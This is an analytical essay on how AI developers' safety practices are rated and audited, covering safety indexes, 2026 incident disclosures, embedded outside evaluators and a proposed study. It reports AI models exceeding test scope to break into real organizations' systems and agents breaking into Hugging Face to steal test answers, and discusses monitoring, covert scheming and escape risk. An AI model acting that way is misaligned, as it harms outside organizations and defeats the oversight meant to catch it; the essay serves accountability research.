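The institute keeps individual grades confidential and publishes only averages, so a 2.0 could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave an A and half an F. Reviewers who choose their own weights can also disagree while accepting the same facts. One might give Meta credit for a decent whistleblowing policy, and another might think the policy is worthless if the company enforces agreements that silence former staff.

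Fixed criteria should help raters agree, as they did when reviewers checked hospital patients' notes. In the framework study, one researcher scored three of the four groups of criteria, and another scored the fourth, governance, which included risk culture. Two others then reviewed the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This probably caught mistakes, but it can't show how often two people scoring separately would have agreed.

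Ratings also differ between scorecards. The framework study gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to Meta's framework making more explicit commitments and AI Lab Watch covering a wider range of practices, such as published research.

Anthropic and OpenAI come first and second in both the Index and the framework study, but this agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. The Index uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence to assess frameworks, although its panel gives its own grades. If SaferAI overlooked an important passage in a framework, the Index's reviewers might easily have overlooked it too. The Index also uses Stein-Perlman's list of research papers.

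### Whether the scores predict anything

A useful rating of safety practices should help predict how companies will behave later. Stelling and colleagues leave to future work whether stronger commitments are associated with better practice. The Future of Life Institute keeps most of its indicators the same between editions so that readers can follow each company over time, but a company may get a C twice only because its reputation hasn't changed.

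Promises to stop development provide a small test of the ratings. In the framework study, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI tied for the highest score, 50%, for their policies on halting work if safeguards proved inadequate. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and the 2026 Index reports that Meta had also weakened its commitment. At least two of the four top scorers have thus since been criticized for retreating from the commitments that earned them the score. This criticism is somewhat unfair to them, because companies that never promised to pause can't be criticized for breaking that promise. But it suggests that the score is a better measure of what a company is willing to say at the time than of what it will do under pressure.

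A test that compared whole companies would have little statistical power. The December 2025 edition of the Index covered only eight companies, so a correlation between grades and later conduct would have to be about 0.7 to reach the usual threshold for significance. Researchers would learn more by checking individual promises. For example, xAI promised in its framework to share the results of safety evaluations, but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing them. The 12 frameworks probably contain hundreds of promises specific enough to check, although the results for promises from the same company are likely to be correlated.

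### The case for public grades

The raters mainly argue that companies face strong pressure to move quickly and need some pressure in the other direction. In its summary of the Index, the Future of Life Institute says it wants to make practices "visible and comparable" so that companies' reputations depend on them. This can work even if the grades don't predict accidents, as long as companies care about their grades and can't improve them without some real work.

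Some evidence suggests that ratings lead to disclosure. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reports that five leading companies took part in the December 2025 survey for the first time. Five of the nine companies answered in 2026, though xAI, which had answered before, did not. Google DeepMind has not published its internal whistleblowing policy, but outsiders know more about it because the company answered the survey. The institute gives no points where it has no information, so a company with decent rules has good reason to reveal them.

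Written commitments also let outsiders see when a company changes its policy. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of Google DeepMind's framework and found that the earlier one named three internal councils that oversaw safety decisions, while the later one mentions only an "appropriate governance function". xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places between the draft and final versions of its framework. Written commitments also give courts something specific to judge a company against. Under a California law, companies can face fines of up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

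It is harder to show that ratings have made companies safer. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the voluntary system seems to be eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement. Companies might have retreated further without the grades, but this is hard to test because the raters cover nearly all the leading developers, leaving no ungraded group for comparison, and because new laws have been pushing companies to publish frameworks at the same time.

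### Inexpensive improvements

Raters could easily fix several of these problems. The easiest change would be to publish every reviewer's grades without naming the reviewers. Readers could then see how much the reviewers disagreed, and whether a drop from C+ to C was larger than the usual difference between two reviewers.

The institute could also publish two scores, one for practices and one for incidents. Readers who care about both could still combine them. Researchers could compare this year's practice score with next year's incidents without counting the same events twice, though they would also have to adjust for this year's incidents.

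The June 3 cutoff limits the evidence reviewers are given, but they can still learn about later events. A week after reviewers received the grading sheets, Anthropic's chief executive said in an interview that he didn't know how the military had used the company's model in the Iranian strike. Anyone still grading could have seen that news. Raters could save dated copies of each company's documents and have people score the practices soon after the cutoff, before anyone adds the incidents. Researchers could later have new reviewers rescore the same documents.

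Blinding would work for some of the evidence. An assistant could remove company names from passages about safety drills or anonymous reporting, then give each scorer every company's passage on one topic. Some passages would still be easy to recognize, since only Anthropic has a "Responsible Scaling Officer". For those, raters could at least measure how much the name matters by showing readers the sentence about taking safety and security seriously, and telling a randomly chosen half that it came from Anthropic and the other half that it came from xAI. Any difference between the two groups' average scores, beyond what chance would produce, would come from the name.

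SaferAI is also well placed to test whether its ratings change anything. Its researchers suggest improvements for every company on all 65 criteria. In the next round, they could publish the suggestions for a random half of the criteria and hold back the rest until companies had updated their frameworks. If companies improved more on the published half, the suggestions would probably be the cause, although companies might have neglected the other half to make time. A company can also follow a suggestion by rewriting one sentence of its framework, so the researchers would need to check some of the new promises against events, such as whether a company that promised to publish its safety tests did so when it released its next model.

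## Incident reports and outside evaluators at AI developers in 2026

Reviewers for the AI Safety Index can mark a company down only for incidents they know about, and the next edition's reviewers will know about many more. In the second half of 2026, several AI developers and one government institute disclosed that models had acted on real outside systems during tests. Incident counts are a poor way to compare developers, because a company that searches its records and publishes what it finds can look worse than one that does neither. Evaluators working inside a company could collect better evidence, and Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that fall that they would let some in.

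### Models that acted on real systems

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth. All four happened during tests of hacking ability built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the real internet. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its released models.

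The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a separate incident on August 4. The institute had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations.

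Other developers had similar cases. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) covers an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and patterns across the industry. Painter is president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

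Anthropic found its first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did in each test. It wanted to disclose quickly, so it relied on an AI agent for the search, which missed one set of transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering files to share with METR, and found a fourth case, a break-in from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

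### How searching makes a developer look worse

Anthropic's count rose from three to four because its staff looked in more places, and its models had not become more dangerous. Counts of near misses have the same reporting bias. A hypothetical example with two developers shows how large this bias can be.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Actual incidents | 10 | 10 |
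| Share of incidents that staff find | 90% | 20% |
| Incidents found | 9 | 2 |
| Share of those that the company publishes | 100% | 50% |
| Incidents published | 9 | 1 |

The two developers are equally safe, but A appears nine times as dangerous. Even if B had 40 incidents, it would find eight and publish four, so it would still appear less than half as dangerous as A. Using B as a model of good safety culture would therefore mean copying a developer that doesn't check its logs.

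Incident rates also depend on what a developer counts. The same company's rate is one in 47,000 when based on three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, and about one in 120 million when based on four in 481 million. The UK institute's rate is about one in five (nine in 43). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, while most of the 481 million transcripts probably came from settings where Claude could not have reached a real system.

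The wider search found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, which gives some idea of how many it is still missing. A search that catches only half of such incidents would have about a 6% chance of finding all four, so this one probably catches most incidents of this kind. But Anthropic knew what those four looked like when it designed the search, and an incident that left different traces might be much harder to spot.

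An evaluator could better estimate the number of real break-ins by hiding made-up ones among the real transcripts without telling the searchers. If the searchers found 30 of 40 planted break-ins and nine real ones, the estimated number of real break-ins would be about 12. Researchers could then compare developers by these estimates instead of by the numbers they publish.

Disclosure does not prove that a developer has a good safety culture, because a developer that publishes nine incidents has still had nine incidents. Some companies may disclose because they have little choice, for example if the organization whose systems the model entered is likely to notice. In the British case, the testers held the records and published first, so the disclosure is evidence of the institute's openness, not Anthropic's.

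### Low risk without strong safeguards

Anthropic publishes risk reports on how dangerous it thinks its models are. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one of these reports for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk was low for catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend.

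Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

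If they are right, Anthropic's clean record on catastrophes is little reason to admire its practices. Imagine two developers whose models each make ten attempts a year at something catastrophic. The careful developer's safeguards miss one attempt in 100, and the careless developer's miss half. The table gives the chance of a catastrophe within a year, depending on how often an attempt succeeds once past the safeguards.

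| | Weak model (succeeds 1 time in 1,000) | Strong model (succeeds 1 time in 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 0.01% | 5% |
| Careless developer | 0.5% | 94% |

With the weak model, the careless developer is 50 times as dangerous as the careful one, but it still has a 95% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, because its model is rarely able to cause one. Its record would be a poor guide to what happens when it trains a stronger model with the same safeguards.

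The October review was "relatively lightweight", and METR based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

In an earlier review, METR had already judged a conclusion separately from the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR criticized the survey's sample size and questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including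 its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

A miscounted answer is a fault whether or not the conclusion is true, so it is better evidence of how carefully Anthropic assesses risk than the absence of a catastrophe is, although it is only one answer. METR also wrote an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the risk report, but it recommends that readers use the original review, which preserves a record of what the company wrote before anyone corrected it.

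### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

For both reviews, METR depended mostly on material that Anthropic had prepared. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". The company says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish some safety-relevant information because it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can look at this information and publish their conclusions.

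*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. The company compares the arrangement to regulators' practice of placing resident examiners in the largest banks.

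OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same level of access in September. In November, the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a program in which four outside assessors have more specific tasks.

| Evaluator | Developer | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) that its own tests and monitors may have missed |
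| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How well the company's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behavior |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Signs of trouble in models' internal computations during training |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. OpenAI gives assessors the access it thinks each task needs, which can include unreleased models, source code and conversations with staff. The Chinese finance site 金融界 reports in *OpenAI要把家底给外人看？* (2026) that people who handle sensitive material have to work at OpenAI's offices on OpenAI's devices.

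NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the program as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the program and approves of the choice of evaluators, but agrees that it falls short of the promise. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI says the program meets a different commitment, which companies made in a White House accord, to work with outside evaluators. That is plausible, as Mowshowitz accepts, but it doesn't explain what happened to Altman's pledge.

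Some of the restrictions are reasonable, such as a developer keeping its unreleased models off other organizations' computers. METR has disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

The narrow scope of outside evaluators' tasks is a bigger problem for learning about the company as a whole. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers a single training run. Staff may take more care over the company's largest run than over a dozen smaller ones, so METR could find few problems in that run and miss serious ones elsewhere.

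### What the evaluators can publish

Anthropic has given up the right to veto METR's publications. It can still require redactions in a few categories set in advance, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. A committee of OpenAI's board can read the unredacted reports.

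Redactions can be extensive. Three weeks after Anthropic announced its new terms, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The evaluators say they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, the company could redact anything that wasn't already public, a much broader right than the one it had announced.

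In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thinks these models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers have to take much of this on trust because they can't see the redacted evidence. METR says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might reach a different conclusion.

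The October review was based on little access and had no redactions, while METR had extensive access for the November assessment but had to leave out most of its best evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge both them and the developers. If evaluators published only an overall verdict, companies could more easily get away with choosing friendly evaluators. Outcomes don't show which evaluators are lenient, because lenient and strict ones will both appear right as long as nothing goes badly wrong.

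OpenAI's rule on conversations with staff is probably the most important one for studying safety culture. Apollo Research can't publish information based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The rule protects the company from an employee who is mistaken or has a grudge. But if an engineer tells an evaluator that a manager discouraged the team from reporting a problem, and there is no written record of the manager doing so, the evaluator can't publish the claim without OpenAI's agreement. Employees who know that the company may have to confirm their remarks may also be less frank, especially about their managers.

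### Doubts about independence

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff for the job, has no authority that Anthropic can't take away, and is too close to the company. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

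Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic published its terms, and the lack of a veto answers part of the objection. METR also reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, which should help with staffing. But the comparison with bank examiners is still generous to Anthropic, because an examiner works for a regulator with legal powers over the bank, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

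METR has publicly criticized Anthropic in its reviews, sometimes severely. This is evidence of independence, but the criticisms mostly concern arguments and methods. Evaluators may find it easier to tell people they know that a survey was too small than to report that those people cut corners or ignored a colleague's warning. A study of safety culture would have to ask about such conduct.

The other evaluators also have ties to OpenAI. Apollo Research has worked with it on several earlier studies. Goodfire is writing mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz says its role looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may be very useful to OpenAI's engineers, but outsiders should probably not treat it as a check on them.

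Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would also help with independence. If a second team followed the same procedure and got very different results, readers would know that the verdict depended on which team did the evaluation.

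### Records of what staff do

Outside evaluators mostly see a developer's policies and public incidents. An evaluator working inside the company could check how long staff wait for an answer when they raise a safety concern, how often someone delays a release because of one, and which planned tests staff never ran. For example, planners cancelled a meeting about the risks before the Snorre A blowout, and an evaluator with access to the company's records would have seen this at the time.

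Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a system of audits that would collect much of this. They argue that auditors should examine a company's governance, including its safety culture, along with its models and computing hardware. Otherwise an auditor could correctly find that the best-known model is well controlled but miss a riskier one that the company uses internally. They also suggest that learning about a habit of cutting corners from staff interviews could help auditors find technical weaknesses.

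Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, with more access at each level. At the first, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one system and mostly rely on what the company tells them. At the second, they spend months comparing policy with practice. They read release checklists, decision records and logs of concerns that staff raised with managers, and interview people in several departments. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a second-level audit might cost $1 million or more.

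Auditors assess safety culture separately at the third level, where they stay for several years and review major decisions as the company makes them. This could cost several million dollars a year, and the paper's many contributors think it might be possible by early 2027 if investment begins soon. At this level, someone other than the company would have to pay the auditors. Some contributors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could gain from a larger market for audits, though the proposal calls for strict rules on conflicts of interest.

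A study of safety culture can begin before the third level, because the second already provides much of the useful material, such as the decision records and logs. Brundage and colleagues expect culture to change slowly enough that occasional in-depth assessments would suffice, while software would monitor the parts of the company that change from day to day. To make their results comparable, auditors could ask the same questions at each company and score the answers on a fixed scale, as Bloom and Van Reenen did for factories.

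The evaluators now at OpenAI could collect some of these records. METR will see what the company's monitors flagged during its largest training run, and Apollo Research will see records of when staff intervened in training. Both are looking for misbehavior by models, but the same files may show whether anyone read an alert and how long they took to act on it.

### Hindsight inside the company

An evaluator who works at a company during an incident has better information than an investigator who arrives afterwards, but hindsight can make both too harsh. Friendly relations with staff could instead make the evaluator too lenient and lead them to mistake a serious lapse for bad luck.

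Anthropic's explanation of its incidents shows how hard it is to avoid hindsight. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes them to a failure of operational security and two tendencies in the company's models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic notes that it had described both tendencies in documents published with earlier models, which is better than a diagnosis nobody had thought of before the incidents. But those documents describe many tendencies, and it is easy to pick out the two that fit afterward.

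Brundage and colleagues recommend extra reviews after serious incidents. These reviews may well help a company fix the cause, but a researcher who combined them with routine reviews would have much more detail on the companies that had incidents, and the extra detail would all come from people who knew about those incidents. Routine reviews alone are safer for comparing companies, provided the evaluators date their judgments and don't revise them later.

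The judgments in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) already come close to this. The report covers the same four weeks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and assesses the risk of AI agents inside each company escaping that company's control. METR began the work in February, more than five months before Anthropic's first disclosure. The January break-in had already happened, but nobody found it until August, so it couldn't have influenced the evaluators' view of Anthropic in the spring.

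## A prospective study comparing AI developers

In its spring report, METR assessed the risk of AI agents escaping control, but not how managers and staff treat safety. Researchers could study safety culture in a similar way by recording every large developer's practices on a set date and counting the incidents that follow.

The protocol proposed below borrows from earlier cases, including the blinded interviews of the World Management Survey, but is untested as a whole. Its main weakness is the small number of developers to compare.

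### Enrolling developers

Researchers would start with a rule for which developers to include, and they could take one from California's SB 53. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

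The study should use the computing threshold and ignore revenue, because revenue depends on outcomes. A developer that lost its customers after an accident could fall below $500 million and drop out of the study just when it became most informative.

Once enrolled, a developer would stay in the study. If it went bankrupt in the second year, its practices and incidents up to then would still count. If a rival bought it, researchers would keep its earlier record separate and continue to follow its models where they could. Someone who waited until 2031 and studied only the developers still in business would undersample failures.

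Developers that refused to take part would also stay on the list. Outsiders can test a released model without its developer's cooperation, so researchers could check whether these developers' models behaved worse than the participants' models. If they did, the participants would probably be more careful than average.

### Recording decisions as well as attitudes

On the set date, researchers would collect the same records from every developer, covering the previous 12 months.

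| Subject | What researchers would record |
|---|---|
| Stopping a launch | Who has the authority to stop or delay a release, and each time someone used it |
| Concerns | Days from when someone raises a concern to a recorded decision |
| Testing | Which safety tests staff planned for each release, and which they ran before launch |
| Promises | Which published commitments fell due, and which the developer kept |
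| Dissent | Where people who objected to a decision two years ago work now |
| Attitudes | Anonymous survey answers, including whether staff had concerns they didn't raise |

The exact definition of a measure can change which developer looks better. Suppose staff at two developers each raise 20 concerns. Managers at the first decide each one in ten days, while managers at the second decide the ten easy ones in two days and leave the ten hard ones open. If the study counts only decided concerns, the second developer looks five times as fast. It would be better to compare the share of all concerns decided within 30 days, which is 100% at the first developer and 50% at the second.

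Researchers would need internal records because a published policy may not describe what a developer does. In a complaint, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including on loss of control, and then released models without publishing them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

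The staff survey would be the easiest part to run, but relying on it alone would be risky. Morrow and colleagues describe the usual theory that an organization's culture shapes employees' beliefs about safety, those beliefs shape their behavior, and their combined behavior largely determines how the organization performs. In the pooled studies Morrow and colleagues cite, survey scores correlate with safe behavior at 0.43 to 0.61 but with accidents at only −0.22 to −0.39. The correlations with behavior may be higher partly because staff reported the behavior themselves.

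The theory also assumes that a company's decisions reflect what its employees want. The online essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* argues that they might not. In its example, a company must choose between a certain loss of 20% of its market and a 10% chance of destroying the world. A company can't lose more than everything it has, so financially the end of the world is no worse for it than bankruptcy. The gamble costs it 10% of its value on average, which is less than the certain loss. The company might therefore take the gamble even if every employee would prefer not to.

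The essay describes several ways this could happen that a survey could easily miss. One is selective hiring. If the true risk is 10% but the company attracts only people who think it is close to zero, staff will sincerely report that the company is careful. Another is that recognizing the danger might require three facts, each known to a different team, so no team has much reason to worry.

Dissent can also be a coordination problem. Each employee may object privately but expect that anyone who refuses will be replaced by someone more compliant. An anonymous survey could detect this if it included questions about the particular decision. If the only questions were about whether employees cared about safety, the company would score very well despite these private objections.

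The essay offers these mechanisms as possibilities, not as a description of AI developers. In the comments, someone who appears to work at OpenAI calls selective hiring "very real", because many people who worry about extinction refuse to join. This commenter doubts that divided information makes much difference, and thinks worried staff have mostly left because they felt sidelined, not because anyone fired them. These are one person's impressions. Another commenter suggests that many employees support risky decisions because they expect a more reckless rival to take over if their own company fails, in which case the company may be doing what its staff want.

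Records of decisions would help researchers tell these explanations apart. For example, researchers could check whether the person who approved a launch had seen the risk team's report, and what share of objectors had left their team two years later. They would also need the same figure for colleagues who hadn't objected, because if half the objectors had left but so had 45% of the others, there would be little sign of retaliation.

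Decisions can also be better than employees' attitudes. For example, an engineer may think a safety review is a waste of time but still be unable to launch a model without one.

### Testing whether the blinding worked

An assistant would remove the names of developers, products and people from the records, and any mention of past incidents. Scorers would then rate every developer on one practice at a time, using a scale written in advance. People from other hazardous industries might make good scorers because they are less likely to have heard gossip about the developers.

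Afterwards, each scorer would guess which developer a randomly chosen file came from. With eight famous developers, a random guess would be right 12.5% of the time. If 20 scorers each guessed once at random, they would get 2.5 right on average, and six or more right only about 3% of the time. Six correct guesses would suggest that the files contained clues to the developers' identities.

Scorers who correctly guess the developer may still have scored it without bias. For example, they might judge a review process impressive and then guess Anthropic because they have heard that Anthropic is careful. Researchers could ask scorers what gave the developer away, and check whether those who named a specific clue gave different scores from those who didn't. For practices that are hard to disguise, researchers could rely on counts, such as the number of planned tests that staff skipped.

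### Registering predictions

Before counting any outcomes, the researchers would file a dated plan with an outside archive. The plan would state how to combine the records into a single score, which outcome matters most, how long the study will run and what result would count against the score. Without it, they could look through dozens of comparisons and report only the few that were significant by chance.

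They would also register three simpler rankings of developers to compare with the practice score, one each by model capability, developer size and past incidents. Capability is the most important comparison because more capable models can cause trouble in more ways. METR thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because their capabilities were limited. If the richest developers have both the best practices and the most capable models, good practices could appear to cause incidents.

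With eight developers, these predictors can't all go into one statistical model, as they normally would, because four columns of random numbers would, on average, account for about 57% of the variation among developers. A cruder but safer method is to use each predictor separately to predict which developer in each of the 28 possible pairs will have the higher incident rate. Random guesses would be right for about 14 pairs, and a predictor would need to be right for at least 23 to be significant at the 5% level. The practice score would be of little practical use if it were right for 20 pairs and model capability were right for 21.

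Forecasters could provide a better test of what the score adds. Researchers would recruit people with good forecasting records, tell all of them which developers were in the study, and give the practice scores to a randomly chosen half. Each forecaster would then estimate the probability of events such as a developer's next model breaking out of a test environment more than ten times in 100,000 runs.

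One standard way to grade such forecasts is to square the gap between the probability and what happened, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. If the model exceeds ten breakouts, a forecast of 60% gets a penalty of 0.16 and a forecast of 30% gets 0.49. If the half with the practice scores had clearly lower penalties over many questions, the scores would contain information missing from the public record. If not, a developer's reputation and past incidents would be just as useful and much easier to collect.

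### Counting incidents in the same way everywhere

Developers' own announcements would be a poor measure of outcomes because of reporting bias. For example, the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 might have gone uncounted if Hugging Face had been less watchful. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models in an environment without internet access. Agents built on the models exploited an unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

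The study would therefore need two counts made in the same way at every developer. An outside team would make the first by running identical tests on each new model and recording how often the model exceeded its permissions. Embedded evaluators would make the second by searching each developer's internal logs with the same software. The two counts measure different things, since a developer with excellent containment might have a model that often tries to escape but never succeeds.

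Researchers would also have to decide in advance what counts as one incident. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 AI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Whether this counts as one incident or 700 could determine which developer looks worst. It seems more sensible to count each connected series of events once and use the number of agents as a measure of severity.

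The counts then need to be divided by use, as in this invented example.

| | Developer C | Developer D |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents found by the same search | 40 | 12 |
| Hours worked by AI agents | 20 million | 2 million |
| Incidents per million hours | 2 | 6 |

Developer C had more than three times as many incidents as Developer D, but Developer D's agents had three times as many per hour of work. Incidents per hour with internet access might be a fairer measure still, since an agent without it has fewer ways to affect outsiders.

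These would all be surrogate outcomes, like the lesser events that the nuclear industry counts. No one knows whether small escapes by AI agents have the same causes as a future catastrophe, so a developer with few escapes might still be dangerous.

### What eight developers could show

Suppose that eight developers take part for five years, which makes 40 developer-years, and that none has a catastrophe. If each has a probability p of a catastrophe in any year, the chance of 40 clean years is

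(1 − p)⁴⁰.

If each developer independently has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that eight developers go five years without one is (1 − p)^40. This falls to 5% when p is about 7.2%, which is therefore the 95% upper limit on p after a clean record. The rule of three, a common shortcut, divides three by the 40 developer-years and gives 7.5%. At that rate, the eight developers would expect three catastrophes in five years, so a clean record would rule out only very high rates. Lowering the limit to 0.1% a year would take 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 375 years for eight developers.

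Lesser incidents are common enough to compare, but the small number of developers remains a problem. The table shows the weakest correlation between practice scores and incident rates that would be significant at the 5% level.

| Number of organizations | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.71 |
| 13 (a study of offshore installations) | 0.55 |
| 63 (the US nuclear study) | 0.25 |

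Morrow and colleagues say the offshore study lacked statistical power with 13 organizations, and this one would have only eight. The strongest pooled correlation they cite between safety surveys and accidents is −0.39. If the true correlation among AI developers were that strong, a study of eight would have only about a 15% chance of finding a significant result. A significant result would also overstate the relationship, because the correlation would have to be at least 0.71 in magnitude, nearly twice the true figure.

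Researchers could instead compare incident rates between the four developers with the highest practice scores and the four with the lowest. There are 70 ways to divide eight developers into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group of four each, all equally likely if practices made no difference. The clearest possible result is that every low-scoring developer has a higher incident rate than every high-scoring one. If practices made no difference, the probability of a result that extreme in either direction would be 2 in 70, or about 0.03. The next clearest result would not be significant at the 5% level.

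If one developer refused access to its records, the study would have a group of three and a group of four, and the smallest possible p-value would be 2 in 35, or 0.06. With six developers it would be 2 in 20, or 0.10, so no result could be significant. Registering the direction of the prediction would help a little, because the researchers could then count only results in that direction, which halves these figures. But they would have to treat even a strong result in the other direction as a failure.

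A rough calculation shows how large a difference the study could detect. Assume that incident rates vary among similar developers by about half their average, which is roughly a standard deviation s of 0.5 on a logarithmic scale. With n developers in each group, the ratio between the groups' rates that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is about

exp[2.8 × s × √(2/n)].

With s at 0.5 and n at 4, this is 2.7, so the study could reliably detect a difference only if low-scoring developers had almost three times the incident rate of high-scoring ones. The formula treats the spread as known, and estimating it from only eight developers raises the ratio to a little over three. For comparison, random safety inspections in California reduced injuries by 9%. An effect that small would have about a 6% chance of reaching statistical significance in this study, compared with 5% if there were no effect.

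A million extra test runs would measure each developer's incident rate more precisely, but the developers would still differ for reasons unrelated to safety culture. Repeated measurements of the same developers also add less information than independent ones. Five years of quarterly records from eight developers make 160 observations, but if half of the variation in incident rates comes from lasting differences between developers, they carry only about as much information as 15 independent observations.

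The study could still produce useful evidence. If the true incident rate at low-scoring developers were twice that at high-scoring ones, their observed rate would be higher about 98% of the time, although the difference would be statistically significant at best about half the time. If the true rates were equal, the low scorers' observed rate would be higher 50% of the time. A result in the predicted direction should therefore make a regulator somewhat more confident in the scores, but it wouldn't justify claiming that science has identified the best safety culture. The study would also leave a dated record of each developer's practices. If one of them had a catastrophe in 2032, investigators could compare its practices with those of the other seven, using descriptions written by people who didn't know it would happen.

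### Incident reports under state laws

Three states have passed laws that could supply some of the data. The law firm Morrison Foerster compares them in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. All three laws use the same thresholds for computing and revenue.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
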